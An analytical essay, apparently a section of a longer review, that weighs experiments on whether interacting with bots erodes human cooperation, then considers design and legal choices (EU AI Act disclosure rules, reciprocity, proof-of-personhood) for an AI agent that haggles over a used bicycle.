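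Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, tested directly whether behavior toward a bot carries over to people. In two studies, 4,171 Americans made 83,411 decisions. Each participant played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with one partner and then ten with another. The first partner was always a program, which the instructions described as either a robot or another participant. Depending on the condition, it cooperated every time, defected every time, chose at random or played tit-for-tat. The second partner was a real person and was described as one.

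People cooperated less with their first partner if they thought it was a robot. The table shows how the first partner then affected people's odds of cooperating with the second. A figure below 1 means less cooperation.

| First partner | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled a bot, compared with labelled human | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Played tit-for-tat, compared with random moves | 3.11 | 1.93 |
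| Always cooperated, compared with random moves | 1.86 | 1.60 |
| Always defected, compared with random moves | Similar at first, lower from round 3 | Similar at first, lower from round 4 |

Odds are the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting, so someone who cooperates half the time has odds of 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.48 lowers cooperation to 32%, and multiplying by 0.74 lowers it to 43%. The average fall across all participants would be smaller, because some people almost always or almost never cooperate, no matter who they met before.

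These estimates hold constant how much the participant cooperated in the first ten rounds, which probably makes them conservative. Someone who cooperates often with a robot is likely to be a more cooperative person than someone who cooperates equally often with a human, and so should treat the next partner better.

The first partner's behavior affected cooperation at least as much as its label did. In Study 1, meeting a partner that played tit-for-tat rather than at random multiplied a participant's odds of cooperating by 3.11, while meeting one labeled a robot rather than a human multiplied them by 0.48. The two effects did not interact significantly, so we can multiply them. The odds of cooperating were therefore about 1.5 times as high for participants who had met a tit-for-tat robot as for those who had met a supposed human playing at random. The combined figure for Study 2 is almost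 the same, but there the benefit of tit-for-tat had disappeared by about the fifth round.

The studies' results differ partly because Harrell and Traeger formed the second pairs differently. Study 1 paired people from the same condition, so two people who had each just played with a robot could reduce each other's cooperation. Study 2 paired people at random, so it gives a better estimate of how meeting a robot affects one person. If dealing with robots became universal, however, most people would meet partners who had also been dealing with robots, as in Study 1.

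In Study 1, participants who had met a robot were afterwards less convinced that their second partner was a real person, by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. Suspicion of the new partner could therefore explain some of the apparent carry-over. Adjusting for suspicion did not change the result, but participants reported it only after playing, when their partner's moves could have influenced their answers. In Study 2, suspicion of the second partner did not differ significantly between the two groups, and people who had met a robot still cooperated less.

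Harrell and Traeger think a loss of empathy causes the carry-over. In Study 2, before the first game began, participants rated how compassionate they felt towards their partner and how hard they were trying to see things from the partner's side. Those expecting a robot scored nearly a point lower. People with higher scores later cooperated more with the new human, and adjusting for the scores moved the odds ratio for the robot label from 0.74 to 0.82. By this measure, empathy accounts for about a third of the carry-over. But Harrell and Traeger didn't vary empathy itself. People who feel more for any partner may be kinder to everyone, in which case raising someone's empathy towards a robot would do little to increase their cooperation with the next human.

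### What the carry-over experiments leave open

The strongest objection to using these results in the argument is that the first game left nobody in doubt, since half of the participants read that their partner was a robot and half read that it was a person. If people treat a possible machine as a person, as they did in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, doubt may not reduce their empathy, and there would be no loss of empathy to carry over.

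Machines that people don't recognize can change how people treat each other without causing any doubt. Everyone who read that the first partner was a participant had actually played with a program. They then cooperated more with a real person if the program had played tit-for-tat, and less, after a few rounds, if it had always defected.

It is also unclear whether the robots lowered later cooperation or the supposed humans raised it, because no group went straight to the second game. If ten rounds with a supposed human put people in a friendly mood, the gap would appear even if robots had no effect. Machines would then reduce cooperation only where they replace dealings with people, not where they add to them.

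The effect may also be brief, since sessions averaged about ten minutes in Study 1 and 13 in Study 2. Harrell and Traeger did not tell participants who would get the robot's earnings, and many people who aren't told assume that nobody does. The carry-over could be weaker if a person received the machine's earnings.

Dealing with machines may also affect how people punish each other. Harrell and Traeger describe experiments by Zhang and others in which people who had dealt with an unfair algorithm were less willing to punish an unfair human afterwards. Those experiments had no fair algorithm for comparison, so the unfairness may have caused the effect, rather than the fact that it came from an algorithm.

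Oda and colleagues tested outside the laboratory whether kind acts by bots spread. Between April 2025 and January 2026, they gave small awards to people who had posted or commented on Reddit, using accounts that looked either human or automated. The messages praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery. The automated account introduced itself with "I'm a bot, beep boop". The experiment had 2,442 observations in nine conditions, including a control group that received nothing.

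Awards didn't make people more active over the next 12 hours, whichever account gave them. People who won a bot's lottery wrote fewer contributions than the control group (p = 0.027) and fewer words (p = 0.009). Oda and colleagues call this a backfire effect, but they tested many differences without correcting for multiple comparisons. Even the smaller p-value would not be significant after a standard correction for the eight comparisons with the control group on that one measure. There was also little sign that awards affected other users. People praised for moral integrity by a human account later received more votes on their posts, but this result is also not significant after correction.

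Recipients were more likely to write back to the human account, so at least some had noticed the difference. But Oda and colleagues can't tell how many others saw the award, and activity on Reddit varies so much that the experiment could easily miss a small effect. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence against contagion from bots. It also tested small kindnesses from labelled bots, whereas the erosion argument is about people losing goodwill because of machines they can't identify.

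### Norms and punishment

People often cooperate because others would think badly of them, or punish them, if they didn't. In *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023) examined how bots affect this when people know they are bots, in five studies with 7,917 people. In their main game, a helper has money and can give half of it to a beneficiary who has none. If the helper doesn't share, a punisher can give up a quarter of their own money to take away half of the helper's. A trustor then sees what the helper or the punisher did and decides how much money to send that player in a trust game.

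| | Beneficiary is human | Beneficiary is a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers who share | 86% | 59% |
| Punishers who punish a helper for not sharing | 48% | 27% |
| Extra trust that a helper earns by sharing | 54 points | 36 points |
| Extra trust that a punisher earns by punishing | 21 points | 5 points |

Trust here is the percentage of their money that trustors send. Sharing with a bot earns less trust, and refusing to share with one brings less punishment. The rows may be linked, because punishing the refusal earns the punisher almost nothing and so is hardly worth the cost.

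Observers might protect people less if they weren't sure whether a victim was human. If they thought a beneficiary had an even chance of being a bot, and punished at a rate midway between the rates for bots and humans, about 38% would punish a helper who kept everything, compared with 48% when they know the beneficiary is human. The helper could also offer the excuse of having thought the beneficiary was a bot. But if observers treated the beneficiary as human whenever they were unsure, punishment would stay at 48%. Makovi and colleagues always told observers who was a bot, so their figures don't show how observers would respond to doubt.

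The main objection comes from the same experiment, in which the norm of sharing weakened when a bot was the victim, but much less when a bot was the offender or the enforcer. When a bot refused to share with a human, participants punished it 42% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 48% for human offenders. Bots that punished selfish humans earned 19 points of extra trust, almost the same as human punishers. People therefore still enforced the norm of sharing with humans when machines took part.

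Makovi and colleagues attribute part of the problem to uncertainty about what others approve of. In the third study, participants guessed how many others thought that helpers should share, or that punishers should punish. When a participant's guess about sharing was ten points higher, the extra trust they would give a helper who shared was about 2.6 points higher, compared with about 1.1 points for punishing. The trust decisions were hypothetical, and the link may arise because people who think well of others both guess higher and trust more. Participants also underestimated how widely others agreed with the norms, which suggests that simply telling people the true level of agreement could help.

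As a remedy, telling people that others supported sharing had mixed results. In the fourth study, Makovi and colleagues invited earlier trustors back after about a year and told them that 93% of people thought helpers in their situation should share. The extra trust for bots that shared with people rose from 44 to 55 points, but the extra trust for people who shared with bots did not clearly change. In the fifth study, which used a separate comparison group, the extra trust for people who shared with bots was 46 points instead of 37, but bots that shared with people did not clearly gain.

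Both studies counted only participants who believed the message, but the comparison group in the fifth study included everyone. People who believe a cheerful message about others may already be more trusting, so the 9-point estimate is probably too high.

The later experiment by Makovi and colleagues, in which people believed their partners in a public goods game were machines, is more encouraging about punishment. Some groups could pay to reward members, some to punish them, and some to do either. Rewards alone and punishments alone both raised contributions, but people still gave less to supposed machines than to supposed humans. When both were available, the gap was no longer detectable, with a 95% interval from 1.5 tokens more for supposed machines to 2.3 tokens more for supposed humans.

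Part of this improvement may come from treating humans worse. Having both tools rather than only one raised contributions to supposed machines by 1.8 tokens and lowered contributions to supposed humans by 1.0. The drop could be due to chance, but if it is real, it accounts for about a third of the reduction in the gap between the two.

Players punished on only 2–4% of the possible occasions, and Makovi and colleagues suggest that the threat was enough. When only rewards were available, people who thought their partners were machines tended to give less after earning two or three rewards, as if testing how little they could get away with. This tendency disappeared when punishment was also possible. The researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested on new data.

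### Reputation

People prefer to help those who have helped others, so generous people can benefit from their reputation. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, tested whether this still happens when some players are bots. They placed two people and two bots in a ring. In each round, a player saw how much the next player had given to someone else, then decided how many of 10 tokens to give that player. Tokens increased in value when given. The bots gave the next player exactly what that player had given.

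Some participants knew which members of the ring were bots, while others believed that everyone was human. The bots played the same way in both conditions, but the people who knew about them gave 0.54 tokens less. This is the best evidence that reputation doesn't fully make up for the loss of cooperation.

Separate estimates for bot and human recipients weaken the case for wider damage. Participants who knew about the bots gave about 0.7 tokens less if their recipient was a bot. If their recipient was the other human, they gave almost exactly as much as participants who thought everyone was human. Only about a third of participants were in that position, so the estimate is too rough to rule out a small fall. These participants also never gave to a bot, so they had no chance to get used to giving less. Still, merely knowing that two of the four members were bots did not noticeably reduce what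 people gave each other.

Reputation also continued to affect giving when people knew about the bots. Participants gave a recipient about 0.38 tokens more for every extra token the recipient had given to someone else, and this figure did not differ significantly between the two conditions. A record of generous behaviour can therefore guide people even if they know the player who earned it is a machine. It might also help someone who isn't sure whether the player is human, because it is informative either way.

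In a second experiment, which involved no deception, Harrell and Traeger asked people to make a series of single decisions. People were less willing to help bots, even when a third party could reward them for it or when the bot had helped others. They were also less likely to help someone who had helped a bot than someone who had helped a person, and more forgiving of those who had refused to help a bot. This resembles the pattern with punishment. People still earn credit for helping other people, but less for helping machines.

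### From one decision to many

A small loss in a single game could grow if people keep adjusting to each other. Suppose that everyone in a group contributes a fixed amount *a* plus a fraction *b* of what the others gave on average in the previous round. Contributions stop changing when the average x reproduces itself:

x = a + b × x, which gives x = a/(1 − b).

With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.8, the group settles at 5 tokens. A group that starts at 10 tokens gives 9 in the next round, then 8.2, then 7.6, and gets close to 5 after about ten rounds.

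Now suppose that doubt makes people match each other less closely, which lowers b. Atella-Suri and Kube estimate that b fell by 0.14 among conditional cooperators in Bonn. Lowering b from 0.8 to 0.66 would reduce the settling point by over 40%, from 5 tokens to 2.9. But they also estimate that these people gave 0.75 tokens more when others gave nothing. Including this increase raises a to 1.75 and brings the settling point back to 5.1 tokens.

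The two changes cancel out in groups that would have settled at about 5.4 tokens (0.75/0.14) without doubt. Doubt slightly raises the level in groups that would have settled below that point and lowers it in groups that would have settled above it.

| Fixed amount *a* | Matching *b* | Settles at, before | Settles at, after both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
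| 1 | 0.94 | 16.7 | 8.8 |

The last two rows use 0.94, the actual rate of matching in Bonn when nobody could use AI. On these figures, doubt could lower cooperation a lot in a group that cooperates well, but hardly at all in one that already cooperates little.

The estimates are too uncertain for a forecast. With a = 1 and b = 0.8, the group settles at anywhere from about 2 to about 10 tokens when both changes are set to the ends of their 95% intervals, though the most extreme combinations are unlikely. With the smaller changes estimated for all participants, +0.28 and −0.06, the group settles at 4.9 tokens.

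We therefore can't assume that the 2-token drop from the one-shot game in Bonn would persist, let alone grow. It could shrink to nothing or roughly quadruple, depending on how people respond to each other. Players in a repeated game would also learn how the others behave. Atella-Suri and Kube make this point and suggest repeated games as a next step.

The same formula can describe a group with a hidden machine. Suppose one of four players is a program, and the other three are people with a = 1 and b = 0.8 who think everyone is human. Each person's contribution settles at 13.6 tokens if the program always gives 20, and at 2.1 if it always gives nothing. In Mutzner and colleagues' experiment, however, the program's contributions had little effect on people's contributions. Real groups may be much less sensitive to one member than a simple model of matching implies, which is a reason to distrust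 predictions of large effects in either direction.

The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* describes a population model by Hintze and Adami in which artificial agents copy the behaviour of the players around them, which would make the agents hard to recognize from their choices. These agents made it easier for cooperation to take hold in a public goods game. The result shows that machines that blend in need not erode cooperation, but it relies on assumptions about how players adapt rather than observations. Across the experiments as a whole, the review concludes that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation.

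### The weakest premise

The weakest premise is that doubt itself lowers cooperation. It is the only one that a large experiment has tested directly and failed to support. The other premises (carry-over, weaker punishment and weaker reputation) have better evidence, but almost all of it comes from people who *knew* they were dealing with machines. That evidence can't make up for the lack of support for the first premise, because if people treat a possible machine as they would treat a person, there is no loss of cooperation to carry over to anyone else.

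The evidence would better fit a different argument, that as people spend more time with machines they know to be machines, they may feel less empathy, cooperate less, and carry some of this into their next dealings with people. The cause would then be knowing that a partner is a machine, and labels that remove doubt could make the problem worse. Cooperation could also weaken without such knowledge or doubt. If many hidden machines behave selfishly, people who take them for humans will think that other people are selfish and act selfishly too.

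Neither alternative shows that doubt is harmless. Dvorak and colleagues' players saw no results until the end, so they had no chance to become cynical. None of these experiments tested the original argument, which would require letting people play many rounds with partners who may be machines and then observing how they treat someone they know to be human.

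## Choices for agents that act among people

Suppose someone has an AI agent sell their old bicycle, answering messages from strangers and haggling over the price. The owner would accept as little as £80 and a buyer would pay up to £120, so any price in between leaves both better off. At £100, each gains £20. If they don't agree, both miss out on that gain, though the owner may find another buyer and the buyer another bicycle.

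Wang and colleagues mention that Walmart already uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers. In the bicycle example, the agent's maker chooses what the agent tells buyers and how it bargains. The platform chooses what buyers can see about sellers and whether sellers must prove that they are people.

### Disclosing that the agent is a machine

Disclosing that a seller is a machine may put some buyers off. In Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, labelling a partner a "bot" lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points. Suppose 60 of every 100 buyers would agree on a price of £100 with a seller they took for a person, but only 50 would with a known machine. The ten lost deals would cost owners £200 in total and buyers the same. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because people in a marketplace can try someone else, unlike players in a laboratory.

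Disclosure can also worsen the terms of deals that go through, as the AI label did in Godazgar and colleagues' bargaining groups. Taking their 18% penalty off the owner's £20 gain lowers the price from £100 to £96.40, which shifts £3.60 from the owner to the buyer. A maker who wants to please owners will count that loss against disclosure, but a regulator has less reason to.

The argument for letting machines pass as people therefore rests mainly on the lost deals. *Human-Machine Interactions*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment, gives the example of a help desk, where a bot might help callers faster if they took it for a person. A platform could also announce that some sellers use agents but not mark which ones. In Dvorak and colleagues' study, players who were unsure in this way treated their partners much as they treated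 people. A buyer who pays a hidden agent £5 extra out of sympathy still benefits its owner.

However, a general announcement doesn't let buyers refuse a particular agent. Someone may accept a hidden agent when buying a £5 book but object to one when buying a £2,000 car. Buyers also learn less without labels. After meeting several pushy agents, they may conclude that people have become pushy, whereas labels helped participants in Jiang and colleagues' study learn whom to trust. A company can also test thousands of phrases on buyers and keep those that raise the price, which buyers have little reason to expect if they think they are dealing with a person.

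Disclosing that it is not human seems the better choice for a bargaining agent. A caller and a help desk mostly want the same thing, but a buyer and a seller want different prices, so the buyer has more to lose from mistaking the seller's agent for a human. The agent's maker can also try to recover some of the deals lost to disclosure by changing how the agent behaves.

### What the law requires in December 2026

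Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems to design them so that people know when they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious or the law authorizes the system for fighting crime. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an agent that negotiates must disclose that it is artificial and whom it acts for. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is a general notice that a website uses AI. The platform's announcement that some sellers use agents would therefore not satisfy the rule.

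The guidelines are not binding. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) deferred formal adoption until translations into all the EU's languages were available. The duty to name the person behind the agent also has a weaker legal basis than the duty to disclose that the agent is a machine, because Article 50(1) mentions only the machine.

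The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2). That article requires companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. The regulation did not delay the separate duty in Article 50(1), and both duties now apply in full.

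The company that provides the agent is responsible for disclosure and can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. A private owner selling a bicycle is not responsible. A platform is responsible if it offers the agent under its own name, but not if it only carries the messages.

An owner who uses a chatbot only for advice, reading its suggested counter-offer before sending it, doesn't have to tell the buyer. The case is less clear when the owner taps "send" on every draft without reading it, but the duty to disclose probably still applies, because the European Commission warns companies not to use the mere possibility of human review to avoid disclosure.

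Suppose that 30 of 100 sellers use agents, and 27 of those agents disclose it. Only three of the 73 unlabelled sellers are then agents, so the chance that an unlabelled seller is a machine falls from 30% to about 4%. But if half of the 70 human sellers take advice from AI, there is still a 48% chance that an unlabelled seller is a human using that advice. Article 50(1) thus reduces doubt about whether a seller is a machine, which did little harm in Dvorak and colleagues' large experiment. It leaves doubt about whether a human seller is taking AI advice, which may have lowered cooperation in Bonn, though the evidence for that is weak.

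California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* is much narrower. It prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity only when the user also means to deceive them about the content of the message, in order to bring about a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who discloses the bot isn't liable under this section. An agent that passes as a person but describes the bicycle honestly probably doesn't break this rule. Current law defines a bot as an account whose activity is all or substantially all automated, so the account may not count if the owner writes the listings and the agent only haggles.

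The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have required bots to disclose at first contact that they are bots and to answer truthfully when asked, but in August 2025 a committee held it back. In October 2025, Newsday (2025) reported that the governor had signed a law requiring platforms to remind users that they are talking to a chatbot. That law concerns companion chatbots, so it probably doesn't cover the bicycle's agent.

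| Rule | Doubt it reduces | Doubt it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | Whether an agent is writing to the buyer directly | Whether a person took AI advice; whether an unlabelled agent is breaking the rule |
| EU, Article 50(2) | Whether AI generated a text, for someone with software to check | Who chose the price; whether a person retyped or reworded AI advice |
| California, section 17941 | Whether a bot is behind a deceptive sales or election message | Whether an honest seller is a bot; whether a person took AI advice |

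### Saying who receives the gain

The agent could introduce itself as "an AI agent selling this for its owner, who gets the money". This corrects the convenient belief that nobody loses when a machine gets a bad deal. Naming a human recipient greatly increased generosity in the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, but it made almost no difference in Godazgar and colleagues' bargaining groups, which are closer to this case. People may think less about who receives the money when they are haggling over a price than when they are deciding whether to share. The agent's maker can therefore expect a small benefit at best.

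The statement has to be accurate. If the platform keeps 10% of the price, an extra £5 from the buyer gives the owner only £4.50, so the agent shouldn't claim that the owner gets all of it. The agent might win more sympathy by adding that the owner is a student behind on the rent, but buyers can't easily check such stories and would learn to ignore them if many agents told them.

Naming the owner would also reduce the owner's privacy somewhat, and a stranger can't easily verify the name. The European Commission suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets, which store electronic credentials, could help by holding proof of an agent's identity and what it is authorized to do.

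### Reciprocating without giving everything away

An agent that lowers its price whatever the buyer does is easy to exploit. Suppose it asks £120 for a bicycle and takes off £10 each time the buyer refuses. A buyer who notices this can refuse four times and pay £80. If the agent instead lowers its price only as much as the buyer raises their offer, a buyer who starts at £80 and goes up in steps of £10 will meet it at £100.

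The best evidence for the second approach comes from Wang and colleagues, who found that students cooperated more with a fair version of GPT-4 than with one that nearly always cooperated. The researchers also paid students for accurately predicting how much other students would cooperate. With the fair version, students predicted more cooperation than they did in games between people. With the version that nearly always cooperated, some students expected others to cooperate in return and some expected them to exploit it.

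But that was a prisoner's dilemma, and haggling gives buyers another way to exploit a predictable agent. A buyer who knows that the agent matches concessions can open at £40 instead of £80, and the two will meet at £80. The agent also needs a rule to prevent this, such as ignoring offers far below what similar bicycles have sold for. Matching can also lose good deals. If a buyer who can pay no more than £95 goes from £80 to £90 to £95, the agent comes down only to £105, although the owner would have accepted £95. The agent could make a lower final offer, but buyers who expect one will wait for it.

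Wang and colleagues also found that people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke their promises. This isn't a good reason to build such an agent, because the agents that always kept their word also cooperated almost unconditionally, and students may have exploited them for that. A bargaining agent can keep every promise and still attach conditions, for example by promising to hold the bicycle until six if the buyer confirms by noon.

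### Faces and feelings

A maker might also give the agent a friendly face or manner. De Melo and Terada (2019), in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, tested this with 945 people in the United States and Japan, who played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Some thought their partner was another participant and others thought it was a machine, but everyone played against a script that used tit-for-tat, starting with a defection.

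Participants saw their partner as a virtual face typical of one of the two countries. When the face was typical of the other country, they cooperated 41% of the time with supposed humans and 34% with machines. When it was typical of their own, they cooperated about equally with both. De Melo and Terada conclude that a shared culture can offset the bias against machines. However, the published averages imply that the difference between the two human-machine gaps could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.15).

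The partner's expressions mattered more than its label. Some partners showed joy when both players cooperated and regret after exploiting the participant. Others showed joy after exploiting the participant and regret after mutual cooperation. Participants cooperated about 45% of the time with the first kind and 29% with the second, though both kinds chose their moves by the same rule. Participants cooperated about 38% of the time with partners whose faces stayed neutral, which was not significantly different from the rate with the first kind. So the evidence that gloating reduces cooperation is stronger than the evidence that warmth increases it. Wang and colleagues are more sceptical, saying that emotional expressions and human-like faces have shown little effect in earlier work.

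The platform would lose almost nothing by stopping the agent from celebrating when it gets a high price. Matching the agent's face to each buyer's apparent ethnicity is much harder to defend, because the platform would have to guess people's ethnicity to profit from their preference for their own group. De Melo and Terada argue against hiding that a machine is autonomous, since people increasingly expect transparency. But an agent labelled as a machine can still mislead buyers if it displays regret it doesn't feel.

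### Showing each agent's record

A record of past sales can guide buyers even when they know that the seller is a machine, as players' records did in Harrell and Traeger's networks. But it may not remove the disadvantage of being a machine. In one version of the public goods experiment by Makovi and colleagues, after every round participants saw what each member had given. They still gave between 1.5 and 5.8 tokens less when they thought their partners were machines.

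Ratings can be biased too. When Makovi and colleagues let participants pay 4 units to give another group member 12, they did so 73% of the time with supposed humans and 47% of the time with supposed machines. Part of the difference may be fair, because members of the supposed machine groups contributed less and so gave each other less to reward. But if buyers rate sellers in the same way, an agent may get fewer good reviews than a person who behaves equally well. The platform could reduce this bias by recording facts, such as whether the seller kept to the agreed price.

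The platform also has to decide whether buyers can punish as well as reward. Having both options helped only when people thought their partners were machines. Where users can't tell who is human, Makovi and colleagues therefore recommend offering only one, probably rewards, because punishment can cause resentment. They tested the versions on different days, so some of the differences in results may come from who happened to take part.

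Most people rarely sell a bicycle, so the owner's record may be nearly empty. The agent's record across thousands of owners would be more useful. Suppose a buyer thinks an agent is equally likely to be a reliable kind, which keeps 95% of its agreements, or an unreliable kind, which keeps 70%. One kept agreement raises the chance that it is reliable from 50% to 58%, and ten raise it to 95%. But an old record can mislead if the maker has since changed the model or if owners give it different instructions, and a buyer can't learn from it whether this owner's bicycle has working brakes.

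### Proving that a seller is a person

An owner with a bad record can open a new account, and one swindler can open a thousand. Proof-of-personhood credentials make this harder without requiring people to give the platform their names. A typical scheme works like this:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. Some issuers use identity documents and others scan the eyes.
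2. The applicant's phone generates a secret number, and the issuer signs it digitally without seeing it.
3. When a platform asks for proof, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that it holds a signed secret without revealing the secret or the signature.
4. The phone also combines the secret with the platform's name to calculate a pseudonym. This is always the same on one platform but different on every other, so a platform can limit each person to one account, but platforms can't use the pseudonyms to link their records.

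If the issuer's checks work, the platform learns that the account's credential was issued to one real person and that no other account there uses it. It doesn't learn who writes the messages. The owner can log in and let an agent take over, paste in a chatbot's replies, or sell the credential. Asking for a fresh proof with every message wouldn't solve this, because the owner could approve messages without writing or even reading them.

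Credentials are therefore better at limiting the number of accounts than at identifying machines. If a borrowed credential costs £20, a swindler needs £20,000 to run a thousand accounts that would otherwise cost almost nothing. Banned sellers also can't start again as easily under a new name, which makes records more useful.

Requiring credentials also harms some honest people. Someone without the right documents or a suitable phone may lose access to the marketplace, and an issuer that makes mistakes or abuses its power can exclude people from many platforms at once. Someone who loses a phone may also lose their good record, unless the issuer can replace the credential without letting anyone hold two.

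A "verified human" badge could make misattribution worse, because many buyers would assume that the person also wrote the messages. For the bicycle listing, "AI agent acting for a verified person" would be more accurate. When a verified seller replies without an agent, the platform can truthfully say that a person holds the account, but it can't say whether that person asked a chatbot what to charge.
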